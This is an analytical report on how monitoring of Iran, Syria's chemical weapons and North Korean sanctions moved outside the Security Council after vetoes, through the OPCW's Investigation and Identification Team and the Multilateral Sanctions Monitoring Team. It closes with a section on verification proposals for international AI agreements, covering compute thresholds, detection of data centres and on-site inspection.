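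The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites under its own statute and treaty agreements, and China and Russia could not block its board's decision on Iran. On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its obligations. China and Russia voted against. Eight days later they defeated the renewal of the Iran panel in the Council, although 85 per cent of the votes cast were in favour, almost the same share as the 88 per cent at the agency. The agency's majority could not make Iran admit inspectors, however. According to the British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, they had not had access to the country's nuclear sites since June 2025 (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)).

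### How often a veto has ended a panel

Vetoes of UN sanctions panel renewals have been rare overall but common in the last few years. Of about 17 panels since 1995, a veto has ended three: Mali in 2023, North Korea in 2024 and Iran, after its brief restoration, in 2026. The total combines the nine expert bodies operating in June 2024, by Kapoor's count, with eight that had closed by then: Rwanda, Angola, Sierra Leone, Liberia, Côte d'Ivoire, Iran, Mali and North Korea. It depends on how one counts groups that the Council merged or replaced. The JIM, which was not a sanctions panel, would be a fourth case in a wider count.

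Most of these bodies had mandates of about a year. The North Korea Panel alone was renewed 14 times, and a rough estimate for all the bodies together is well over 100 renewals, so three vetoes are very few by comparison.

But vetoes ended all three panels within about three years. Eleven panels were working in the summer of 2023, and the restored panel on Iran made twelve, so vetoes had ended a quarter of them by the end of September 2026. Other Council members shared Russia's doubts about sanctions in this period. Security Council Report noted in December 2023 that the Council had also loosened measures on South Sudan and the Central African Republic and opened the way to an end date for those on Darfur, which suggested unease among several members.

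Counting renewals also overstates how well the panels work. The Iran panel formally existed for a year but did nothing. Locetta said that members had delayed or refused the appointment of experts on Yemen and the Central African Republic too, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Blocking appointments attracts less attention than a veto, and the state responsible does not have to explain itself to the General Assembly.

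Syria, Mali, North Korea and Iran were all military partners of Russia when it ended the bodies that investigated them. Such a partnership does not always lead to a veto. Wagner also fought in the Central African Republic, and the panel there survived, though with the trouble over appointments that Locetta described. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the long record of routine renewals mostly concerns panels that did not threaten a permanent member's important interests, so it is a poor guide to whether a body that does threaten them will be renewed.

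## Attribution moved to a treaty organization: the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team

The JIM closed in November 2017. In January 2018 France launched a partnership against impunity for chemical attacks, which more than 40 states supported, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). That spring, the states that wanted attribution to continue took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto.

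### The vote of 27 June 2018

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention normally meet once a year in the Conference of the States Parties. Article VIII of the convention also lets any member call a special session if a third of the members support the request. With 193 members, the sponsors needed the support of 65 states, and they got exactly 65. The session opened on 26 June 2018.

Before the Conference can use the Convention's two-thirds rule, the chair has to postpone the vote for 24 hours and try to bring the members to a consensus.

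The United Kingdom proposed the decision with the support of 30 other states. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that Belarus, Burundi, Iran, Kazakhstan and Venezuela each proposed an amendment, and that none won more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew a rival draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British draft passed. The British draft won by 82 votes to 24, or 77 per cent of the votes cast. SIPRI counted 26 abstentions. If 18 of those states had voted against the draft, it would have fallen just short of two-thirds.

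Kazakhstan and Uruguay had both voted for Japan's 30-day extension of the JIM in 2017, but Kazakhstan voted against this decision and Uruguay abstained. China, which had abstained on the extension, also voted against. Russia later pointed out, correctly, that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision. It would have failed if it had needed a majority of all members, but under the Convention only votes cast count, a rule that Russia accepted when it joined.

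The OPCW's 2018 decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* required the Technical Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. It covered incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and on which the JIM had not reported. The Director-General created the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) to do this work.

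The decision has no expiry date. To end attribution, Russia would need another two-thirds majority of the voting members to reverse it.

The decision affirms that all perpetrators of chemical attacks should be identified, but it instructs the OPCW Secretariat to identify them only in Syria. The Director-General told OPCW members in November 2025 that a general power of attribution had been "out of the question" in 2018 and that they would have to decide on any other country case by case. A state investigating an attack on its own territory can ask the OPCW for technical help identifying the perpetrators.

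### Whether the Convention allows attribution

Georgy Kalamanov, a deputy trade minister, led the Russian delegation at the special session. Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, argued that only the Security Council and international courts could identify perpetrators when UN member states were involved. He called the OPCW a strictly technical organisation and said the British draft would turn it into something like a prosecutor's office. He said its members had never agreed to this when they joined and could agree to it only by amending the Convention. After the vote, he added that only the Security Council could coerce states and that attribution was an important part of that power.

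If this argument were right, Russia would have a veto over every official attribution outside the courts. It had used its veto seven months earlier to stop attribution in the Security Council, and it now argued that no other political body could take over. Kalamanov blamed the end of the JIM on the Western states that had opposed the Russian draft, although that draft had received only four votes.

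Article VIII supports a reply to both parts of the argument. The Conference may decide on any matter within the Convention's scope, and it must "review compliance". The Secretariat carries out its own duties and any functions the Conference delegates to it. Since the Convention forbids the use of chemical weapons, finding out whether a party has used them is part of reviewing compliance.

The article also requires the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 elected members, to bring especially grave and urgent cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, with "relevant information and conclusions". The Convention's drafters evidently expected the OPCW to reach conclusions about breaches before the Security Council considered them.

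Alexander Orakhelashvili, an international lawyer at the University of Birmingham, still thinks the decision was unlawful. In *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (2020), he argues that the Convention's verification system deals with what weapons a state possesses, while attribution deals with what it did in a particular conflict. He says the Secretariat has a modest supporting role, and that the Conference gave it a "blank cheque" for a task the Convention's drafters had left out. In his view, a correct vote count does not make the decision lawful, because an organisation can follow its voting rules and still exceed its powers.

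He is right that the Convention never mentions a team of this kind, but he struggles to explain the sentence that allows the Conference to delegate functions to the Secretariat. He concedes that the Conference could arguably have set up such arrangements itself, so part of his objection is about which organ does the work. He also rejects Russia's main argument, because establishing who is liable does not in itself coerce anyone and so, he writes, the Security Council has no monopoly on it.

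His practical objection was stronger. The resolution that created the JIM had obliged Syria to give investigators access, and the OPCW could not impose a similar obligation. Orakhelashvili doubted that the Secretariat could examine violations in a country it could not enter. Syria did refuse to admit the IIT as long as Bashar al-Assad was in power, but the team reached conclusions without going there.

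### The gap between the JIM and the IIT

Russia continued to oppose the decision after losing the vote. In July 2018 it told the Executive Council that it would "never recognise" a decision to turn the OPCW into an agency that identified perpetrators. In November Russia and China proposed an open-ended group to scrutinise how the new power would work. Members rejected the proposal 82 to 30, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia-Backed Move to Curb Powers of Chemical Weapons Watchdog Fails*.

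Russia and Iran also insisted on a vote on the OPCW's 2019 budget, the first such vote in its history, as Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding* reported. The budget, which included money for attribution, passed. The IIT most resembles a body with an expiry date at budget time, because the members have to approve its money again. But opponents would need more than a third of the votes to block the budget, and Russia and its allies had far fewer.

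The OPCW also relies on donations for its work in Syria. By March 2026, donors had given or pledged €64 million to its trust fund for Syria missions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). The OPCW had contribution agreements with 28 states and the European Union, and all 28 states had voted for the 2018 decision. Russia can fairly say that the decision's supporters pay for much of the work, though nobody has shown that the donors influenced a finding.

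The IIT began work in June 2019, about 19 months after the JIM closed. Al-Bab's July article *Political pressures expected as new team starts investigating chemical attacks in Syria* (2019) describes Russia and its allies as having tried to delay the team after failing to prevent its creation. The IIT released its first report on 8 April 2020, almost 29 months after the JIM's mandate ended.

Two of the attacks that the IIT later attributed, at Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma in April, took place during this gap. A working inquiry might not have prevented them, since the JIM was operating and had already blamed the government for three chlorine attacks before the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in spring 2017. But the gap certainly delayed investigators, who needed evidence while it was fresh.

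### Five reports and seven incidents

The IIT published five reports between April 2020 and January 2026. The first covered three attacks on Ltamenah (also spelled Lataminah), a town in Hama province.

| Date of report | Incident | Chemical | Party the IIT held responsible | Time from attack to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin; chlorine on 25 March | Syrian government | 3 years |
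| 12 April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government | 3 years 2 months |
| 27 January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government | 4 years 9 months |
| 22 February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | ISIL | 8 years 5 months |
| 21 January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian government | 9 years 3 months |

The JIM had published its findings on Khan Shaykhun less than seven months after the attack. The IIT was slower, partly because it started late and partly because it had to wait for the Fact-Finding Mission, which did not report on the Kafr Zeita attack until January 2022.

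The JIM had investigated different attacks in two of these places. The Marea attack came 11 days after the one that the JIM had attributed to ISIL. In Kafr Zeita (spelled Kafr Zita in the JIM's work), the JIM had been unable to attribute an attack in April 2014.

In March 2024 the British delegation said the two teams had attributed nine attacks to the Syrian government and four to ISIL (*Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom*, 2024). The Kafr Zeita report brought the Syrian government's total to ten. The British figure for ISIL seems to count Umm Hawsh as two attacks because the shelling there lasted two days.

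The IIT names a party if sufficient and reliable information gives it "reasonable grounds" to believe that the party was involved. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard, which requires less proof than a criminal court does. It is close to the lowest of the JIM's three levels, so moving attribution to the OPCW did not raise the standard of proof.

The IIT may identify individuals, groups and governments, but it cannot hold anyone criminally responsible or force anyone to supply evidence. Only the OPCW's governing bodies can make a final finding that Syria broke the Convention. The IIT also cannot reopen a case on which the JIM reported, so the JIM finding that Russia criticized most fiercely, on Khan Shaykhun, remains unchanged.

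The IIT's reports go to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. The OPCW also keeps the evidence for a UN body that prepares case files on crimes in Syria for prosecutors. The General Assembly created that body in December 2016, without needing the Security Council's agreement. An IIT finding could therefore help convict someone years later, even if no political body acts on it.

### How the team investigated Kafr Zeita

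In the autumn of 2016, the government was trying to stop an opposition advance towards the city of Hama. On the evening of 1 October, a yellow gas cylinder hit a cave system in a valley at Kafr Zeita, about 300 metres from a hospital. It struck near two ventilation openings and tumbled down to the entrance. The chlorine it released injured 35 people whom the IIT could name and affected dozens more.

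OPCW (2026) describes how the IIT investigated between March 2024 and December 2025. It considered four explanations:

- Someone released a chemical at the site and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack, so the victims' symptoms were real but the evidence was false.
- Nobody used a chemical, and people planted an empty commercial cylinder and acted out the symptoms on video.
- An aircraft dropped the chemical weapon.
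- Someone launched or spread the chemical in another way.

For each one, the investigators also considered whether a unit could have acted without orders. They took account of Syria's argument that using a chemical in an open valley would have been militarily pointless.

The IIT reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, only three of them from women, and considered data on 13 samples. Four OPCW-approved laboratories and a forensic institute contributed to the chemical work. They measured chloride in the corrosion inside the cylinder, looked for a marker that reactive chlorine leaves in paint, and examined how the brass valve had lost zinc. The IIT used these results to test the two staging theories. Ballistics and trajectory specialists examined how the cylinder could have reached its position, and the team had more than 40,000 trajectories simulated.

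The IIT concluded that a Syrian Mi-8/17 helicopter took off from Hama airbase and dropped at least one cylinder between 7.00 and 7.40 p.m. The Tiger Forces, a government unit, controlled the aircraft. The IIT identified the colonel who commanded them, but the OPCW blacked out his name in the published version.

The IIT's investigation was more independent than the JIM's in one respect. The JIM had not re-examined the Fact-Finding Mission's sources or methods. The IIT obtained the mission's laboratory data, commissioned new analyses of 12 samples and took its own measurements of the cylinder. None of the IIT's outside experts had worked on the incident before.

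Other weaknesses had also appeared in the Khan Shaykhun investigation. The OPCW did not receive the cylinder until 12 April 2017, more than six months after the attack, so it had no control over the cylinder's handling before then. Some witnesses struggled to remember details after eight years or more. The IIT did not visit Kafr Zeita. Assad's government had refused to let the team into Syria, and after his fall, practical and security problems kept it away from the town. Its experts thought a visit would have added little by then, because of the time that had passed and the damage to the area.

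The IIT could not have published this report under the rule Russia had proposed for the JIM in 2017. Kalamanov had made the same complaint about the Fact-Finding Mission's work at Ltamenah and Saraqib, objecting that investigators never went to the sites and that all their samples came from the White Helmets, a rescue organisation that worked in opposition areas and was regarded by Russia as hostile. This is a reasonable worry about where samples come from, but it is much less persuasive against a finding that also rests on the cylinder's damage, its chemistry and its possible flight paths.

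### The suspension of Syria's rights

The Ltamenah report was the first in which the OPCW's Secretariat formally accused a party to the Convention of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In July 2020 the Executive Council condemned the attacks by 29 votes to three, with nine abstentions. The decision needed two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. It passed with one more vote than required.

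In April 2021, the same month as the Saraqib report, the full membership suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office in the OPCW. France led the proposal, with the support of 46 states. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. The OPCW, created in 1997, had never before suspended a member's rights.

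The members had few measures harsher than suspension. Under Article VIII, no party may lose its membership, and the OPCW cannot impose Security Council sanctions. A government willing to use sarin will probably not change course to regain its vote in The Hague, and suspension had little visible effect on Assad's government, which continued to refuse the IIT entry and left its requests unanswered.

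But the OPCW had now attached a consequence to attribution, which the Security Council had failed to do in 2017. OPCW members were able to take away the vote of Syria, Russia's ally, even though Russia and China both opposed it.

### The new government and the hidden weapons

Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's Director-General met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus and brought a member of the IIT, the first to enter the country. Al-Sharaa promised full access. In September 2025 Syrian officials gave the team documents on the Kafr Zeita attack, the first time Syria had cooperated with an IIT investigation.

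The OPCW established a continuous presence in Damascus in October 2025. Its staff interviewed scientists and other specialists from the old chemical weapons programme, whose accounts supported the OPCW's earlier conclusion that Assad's government had not declared everything. By March 2026 OPCW teams had visited eight undeclared places with possible links to the programme and taken 15 samples at three of them. The Secretariat had to evacuate its team on 17 March because of the American and Israeli war against Iran.

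In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared chemical weapons in Syria. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council on 4 June that the cache included rockets of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, where sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people. Flatoff also reports that the new government had by then supported 32 inspection visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs. Syria has since regained its rights in the organisation.

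A change of government, which the OPCW did not bring about, made all this possible. But because the OPCW's mandate was open-ended, it already had a team with experienced staff, case files and the authority to continue when Syria opened up.

### How far the finds confirm the earlier attributions

The inspectors have now found chemical weapons that Syria should have declared and destroyed. Earlier investigators could only infer that Syria had kept such weapons. According to the 2018 decision, it must have done so if it had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The discovery weakens a natural defence to the findings on Khan Shaykhun and Ltamenah, that the government had no chemical arsenal left after it gave up its declared stockpile.

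It does not prove that the government carried out those attacks, because a stored bomb is evidence of what a government possessed, not of which aircraft flew over a town on a given morning. If any of the recovered bombs have filler caps like the one from the crater at Khan Shaykhun, a comparison could strengthen the JIM's case, but the OPCW would need to have examined and documented the bombs thoroughly before destroying them.

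The rockets are most directly evidence about Ghouta, an attack that neither the JIM nor the IIT investigated. They strengthen the case that the government was responsible for that attack, since they show that it had the means, but they cannot confirm any of the two teams' findings.

The finds add very little on chlorine, because the attributions at Saraqib, Douma and Kafr Zeita depended on who delivered the gas rather than who possessed it. The finds also do not affect the two teams' findings against ISIL.

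Investigators could learn more about individual attacks from military records than from the weapons. In December 2025 the Secretariat asked the new government for logs, daily reports and flight records from military sites. Flight data had been the weakest part of the case on Khan Shaykhun, so records from the airbases might confirm or undermine several attributions. Investigators will have to check the records carefully, because the new leaders fought Assad and have an interest in proving his crimes. But the new leaders also have good reason to cooperate if they want Syria's chemical weapons file closed.

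The record will probably stay incomplete. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect his country to ever produce a fully accurate declaration, partly because Israeli air strikes have hit some of the sites.

None of this has changed Russia's position. On 8 October 2025 its ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Executive Council that any attempt to identify violators went beyond the Convention, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). Russia was still objecting in September 2026, four months after the discovery. Its legal argument concerns who may investigate, so it does not depend on what the inspectors find. But Russia has also criticised the evidence from the start, and the hidden weapons have made that criticism harder to defend.

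## Sanctions monitoring moved to a group of states: the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

Eleven states announced on 16 October 2024 that they would continue monitoring sanctions on North Korea through a new Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). They were the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. No treaty organisation could do this work for them. The International Atomic Energy Agency follows North Korea's nuclear activities, but no comparable body checks its arms sales, its oil imports or the workers it sends abroad. Three of the 11 states are permanent members of the Security Council, but the team has no mandate from the Council, so a veto cannot end it.

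38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* describes the MSMT as a voluntary collective. Its steering committee first met in Washington in February 2025. The MSMT works through delegates of its member governments, whereas the Panel's experts served in a personal capacity under UN contracts. It gets its information from those governments, private companies, research groups and the media. Like the Panel, it cannot enter a country or demand documents. It also cannot request information in the Security Council's name, as the Panel could, although many governments did not answer the Panel's requests.

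### Thirteen months without a report

The Panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024, and the MSMT published its first report 13 months later, on 29 May 2025. The states took five and a half months to announce the team and another seven and a half to produce the report. On its usual schedule of two reports a year, the Panel would have published two in those 13 months.

Security Council Report counted two MSMT reports by August 2026, and a third appeared on 16 September. The Panel would have published about five by then. The gap between MSMT reports has also grown, from less than five months to almost 11. But the American draft that Russia vetoed would have kept the Panel's midterm report confidential, so even if the Panel had survived, it might have published no more than the MSMT has.

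The Panel covered the whole range of sanctions in each report, while the MSMT concentrates on one kind of breach at a time. It has not yet devoted a report to coal smuggling or to North Korea's purchases of missile parts, for example.

### The main figures and the evidence for them

The MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), covers January 2024 to April 2025. The second, *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), came out on 22 October 2025. It covers cyber theft and IT workers from North Korea (the DPRK) who take remote jobs under false identities. The third is *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026).

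| Subject | Estimate | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery and rocket ammunition shipped to Russia in 2024 | Up to 9 million rounds in 49 shipments | One unnamed member state; a research group's estimate is lower |
| Ballistic missiles sent to Russia in 2024 | At least 100 | One unnamed member state; researchers examined the remains of five missiles |
| Troops sent to Russia in late 2024 | More than 11,000 | One unnamed member state; both governments later acknowledged a deployment |
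| Refined oil from Russia, March–October 2024 | More than 1 million barrels | Satellite images of 43 tanker visits |
| Cryptocurrency stolen in 2024 | At least $1.19 billion | Member states and security companies |
| Cryptocurrency stolen, January–September 2025 | At least $1.65 billion | Member states and security companies |
| Workers abroad | 35,600 to 101,280 | Member states and open sources |

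Much of the MSMT's first report relies on governments' own claims. In 19 of the report's 42 numbered paragraphs, the MSMT attributes information to "an MSMT participating state" without naming it. Readers cannot tell whether most of the figures came from one government or several, or how the governments arrived at them.

For example, the MSMT printed two estimates of the ammunition shipped without reconciling them. The Open Source Centre, the British non-profit that later briefed the Council, estimated that Russian ships had carried 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. The unnamed state estimated up to nine million for 2024 alone. The Centre counted only the two main calibres, 122 and 152 millimetres, which may explain part of the difference, and nine million is an upper limit. Establishing a breach does not require an exact number, because the embargo forbids Russia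 to buy any arms from North Korea.

The evidence on missiles is easier to check. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, examined wreckage in Ukraine and identified North Korean missiles by their steering parts, the pattern of bolts around the igniter and Korean characters on the barometers. One missile had parts stamped "113", which may stand for 2024 in the North Korean calendar. If so, Russia fired it within months of its manufacture. The wreckage shows that North Korea supplied missiles, but the figure of 100 still depends on the unnamed state's account.

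On oil, the MSMT used a joint analysis by the Open Source Centre and the BBC. North Korean tankers visited a terminal in Russia's Far East 43 times in eight months, and the analysts estimated that they took away more than a million barrels, twice the annual cap. Governments had reported to the 1718 Committee that only about 300,000 barrels were delivered in all of 2024. The analysts' estimate works out to more than 23,000 barrels a visit, well above the average loads implied by the Panel's figures for 2023. With those smaller loads, the 43 visits would have delivered roughly 500,000 to 740,000 barrels. So Russia probably exceeded the cap from this terminal alone, but perhaps by much less than the analysts estimated.

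The first report went beyond the Panel's work in several ways. It listed six Russian aircraft by registration number and linked them to missile shipments in late 2023. It also described rouble accounts that two North Korean banks under UN sanctions had opened in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. An unnamed state again supplied much of this information.

### Cyber theft and IT workers

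Companies that investigate cyber attacks or trace cryptocurrency, including Chainalysis, Palo Alto Networks and Google's Mandiant, helped the MSMT with its second report. The team counted only thefts that its members could attribute to North Korea with high certainty, so its totals are minimums. The theft of $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 made up about 85 per cent of the total for that year up to September. The United States later claimed that North Korea had stolen another $400 million in the three months after the report, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

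The companies sell protection against such attacks and may gain from publicity about them. But cryptocurrency transactions leave public records, and the MSMT published some of the wallet addresses in its annexes, so outsiders can check part of the evidence, which they cannot do with a government's estimate of ammunition shipments.

The MSMT estimated that 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers were in China and found smaller groups in at least seven other countries. It also found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from IT work or theft. Among other things, it recommended that employers check applicants' identities, avoid paying workers in cryptocurrency and question requests to pay into someone else's bank account.

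38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* calls the MSMT report one of the most detailed accounts of North Korea's cyber operations. The review found particularly valuable the report's evidence that some IT workers had taken part in thefts. In one case, people who were probably IT workers stole cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million from the online game Munchables in 2024, then struggled to move it. The review's main criticism was that the MSMT treated IT workers as part of the hacking operation, although many may only earn wages for the state.

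The same review found that the MSMT described many money-laundering methods without showing how they fitted together or which ones governments should tackle first. Countries with few investigators would have to work that out for themselves. Those countries had relied most on the Panel's reports, so this is a serious weakness in a team meant to replace the Panel.

### Workers abroad

States had until the end of 2019 to send almost all North Korean workers home. The MSMT's third report concludes that at least 17 countries still host them and that their work earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025.

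The MSMT estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 of the workers are in China, 15,000 to 30,000 are in Russia, and only 600 to 1,280 are elsewhere. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gave the total as around 100,000, which is the top of the combined range. The Panel's final report had estimated more than 100,000 workers in about 40 countries. The new range is too wide to show whether the number has fallen.

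Two of the other estimates are hard to reconcile with these totals. According to Meduza's *Up to 25,000 North Koreans may be making military drones in Russia* (2026), the MSMT believes that as many as 25,000 North Koreans work in Russian drone production. That would be at least five-sixths of the North Korean workers in Russia at the end of 2025, although North Korea also sends people to Russian building sites and forests. The MSMT also estimates that workers in Russia earn $7,500 a year on average, generally more than those in China. But even if 35,600 workers each earned the Russian average, they would make only about $270 million in total. The lower estimate of $450 million presumably includes much better-paid people, such as the IT workers.

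The MSMT introduced a useful safeguard with this report. Before publication, it notified 35 countries about North Korean workers on their territory, and it printed replies that contained substantial new information. It also offered to publicise the efforts of governments that investigated or sent workers home. This gives governments some reason to cooperate, even though the team has no power over them.

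### What the states gained

38 North notes that Russia and China had used their seats on the Panel and the Committee to keep breaches by their own companies out of public reports. They have no such influence over the MSMT. Russia's arms trade with North Korea was one of many subjects in the Panel's final report, but it was the main subject of the MSMT's first report, which accused both countries of "flagrant violations".

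The Panel had managed to publish its evidence on the Angara, so the change should not be overstated. But the United States had offered concessions to the states under investigation to keep the Panel running, and the MSMT's members do not have to make such concessions.

Members may still hold back. 38 North warned that those that trade heavily with China might fear retaliation, and that the United States might go easy on Russia during Ukraine ceasefire talks. The worst of these fears have not come true in the three reports, which blame Russia for buying arms and Chinese banks for handling stolen money. However, some members privately gave China most of the information about its own territory in 2024, at least nine months before they published it. Outsiders cannot know what else members have kept private.

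The 1718 Committee, where Russia and China can block any decision, is unlikely to add names from these reports to the UN sanctions list. MSMT members can impose their own sanctions instead. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 the 11 states and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and workers abroad in a joint statement. These sanctions can hurt a company that uses dollars or euros. Unlike a UN listing, however, they do not require a bank in a neutral country to freeze an account.

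Russia cannot close the MSMT, but the team depends on its members staying interested, above all the United States. 38 North pointed out in 2025 that President Trump had played down the North Korean threat and might neglect the team. The United States was still taking part in October 2026. It could stop without a vote, and the MSMT would then lose its largest intelligence service.

### What they lost

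The Russian and Chinese experts on the Panel were often obstructive, but 38 North quotes the view that they provided a "challenge function" and that this "made the final consensus more powerful". When all eight experts accepted a finding about a Russian ship, a government that distrusted Washington had a reason to believe it. The MSMT consists of the United States and ten close partners, so its members' agreement is less persuasive to such a government.

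Security Council Report noted in August 2026 that some Council members appeared to feel the MSMT did not have the same authority as a body mandated by the Council. It suggested that the MSMT's supporters could admit more states, explain how the team operates and hold an informal meeting of Council members on its findings. The United States had already briefed UN members on the team's second report, according to Voice of America's *Protecting the US from DPRK Cyber Crimes*. The team had still not added any states by its third report, in September 2026, which listed the same 11 members as the founding statement.

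Admitting more states would probably help the MSMT more than holding further briefings. 38 North expected neutral governments to ignore the team's requests, because they had little interest in North Korea's weapons and did not want to be seen siding with the West. It expected a better response from multinational companies, which fear losing access to Western banks. A few members from Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia would make it harder to dismiss the team as a Western project, and might help with inquiries in their own regions.

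### Whether the team is illegal

North Korea has denounced the MSMT after each round of criticism. It responded to the first report by calling the team a "bogus group which has no legality in terms of existence and purpose", according to TRT World's *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia*. It argued that other states had no right to investigate how it used its sovereign rights. In September 2026 it said that its relations with other countries rested on treaties and that no third party could investigate them "in any case". It also rejected the UN sanctions.

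38 North had expected Russia and China to call the MSMT illegitimate and politically motivated, since Russia had said much the same about the Panel while a Russian expert served on it. Russia's argument against the OPCW, that only the Security Council and international courts may identify perpetrators, would also rule out any official finding by the MSMT.

The members answer that the Council's resolutions still bind every UN member and that the team helps states carry them out. They do not claim that the team is an adequate substitute for the Panel. In September 2026 they urged the Council to re-establish the Panel "in the same strength and structure" as before, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

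The members have the better legal argument. States do not need the Council's permission to collect and publish information about breaches of its resolutions, and the MSMT does not claim the power to compel or punish anyone. North Korea's appeal to sovereignty is weak because the Council prohibited the arms trade in resolutions that bind both buyer and seller. A UN mandate would not satisfy North Korea, since it does not accept those resolutions. Russia cannot easily make the same argument because it voted for them.

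But the MSMT's reports may still lack authority even if they are lawful, because its members choose the subject, supply most of the evidence and judge whether it is good enough. In the introductions to the second and third reports, they claim "high confidence" without defining the term there. By contrast, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) applies a stated standard of "reasonable grounds" and answers to an organisation whose members include Russia, China and Syria.

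The MSMT was quicker to start because its members needed only to agree among themselves. The states behind the IIT had to win a two-thirds vote and recruit investigators, but they got a mandate that covers states outside their group and a governing body that can act on the findings. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights after two of the IIT's reports, whereas the MSMT depends on governments choosing to act on its findings.

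| | MSMT | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Joint statement by its members in October 2024; no UN or treaty mandate | Decision of the OPCW's member states in June 2018, with no expiry date |
| Membership | 11 states, without China or Russia | A team within the OPCW's staff; the OPCW has 193 member states, including China, Russia and Syria |
| Access | None to North Korea; depends on governments, companies and open sources | None to Syria until 2025; evidence from the Fact-Finding Mission, witnesses, laboratories and outside experts |
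| Delay from the end of the previous body to the first report | 13 months | Almost 29 months |
| Output | Three reports from May 2025 to September 2026 | Five reports from April 2020 to January 2026, attributing seven incidents |
| Acceptance | Some Council members doubt its authority; North Korea calls it illegal | Approved by 82 votes to 24; Russia rejects its mandate; Syria's new government cooperates |

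## What plans for monitoring AI ask of the Security Council

The OPCW's attribution team and the MSMT can both continue without a vote in the Security Council. So could the monitors in the main plans for AI, which rest on agreements between states. In the plans that give the Council a role, it gets involved after the monitor has found a violation.

### What an AI monitor would have to observe

Developers train AI models by running vast numbers of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), on specialised chips. A model trained with more FLOP is usually more capable, so most proposals call for oversight of training runs above a certain FLOP threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

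A monitor would look for chips, the data centres that house them and the training runs that use them. Some plans also cover research, because a better algorithm can produce the same model with fewer calculations.

Large data centres are hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think the size and electricity use of a data centre would probably let intelligence services find one with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The researchers are unsure whether one with the power of 1,000 H100s could be found, and they expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find.

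New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Taiwan is not a UN member, so a monitor would need a special arrangement there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under such an arrangement, a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

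It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing. A satellite can show that a data centre is using power, but not whether it is training a new model or running an old one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin School report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that satellites and spies are of limited use here and that the inspected state has to cooperate. It judges that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, checked by both sides, to analyse the results without exposing secrets.

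Until such technology is ready, Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site, with cameras and measurements of power use. They also suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, few enough to track, but admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new method unnoticed.

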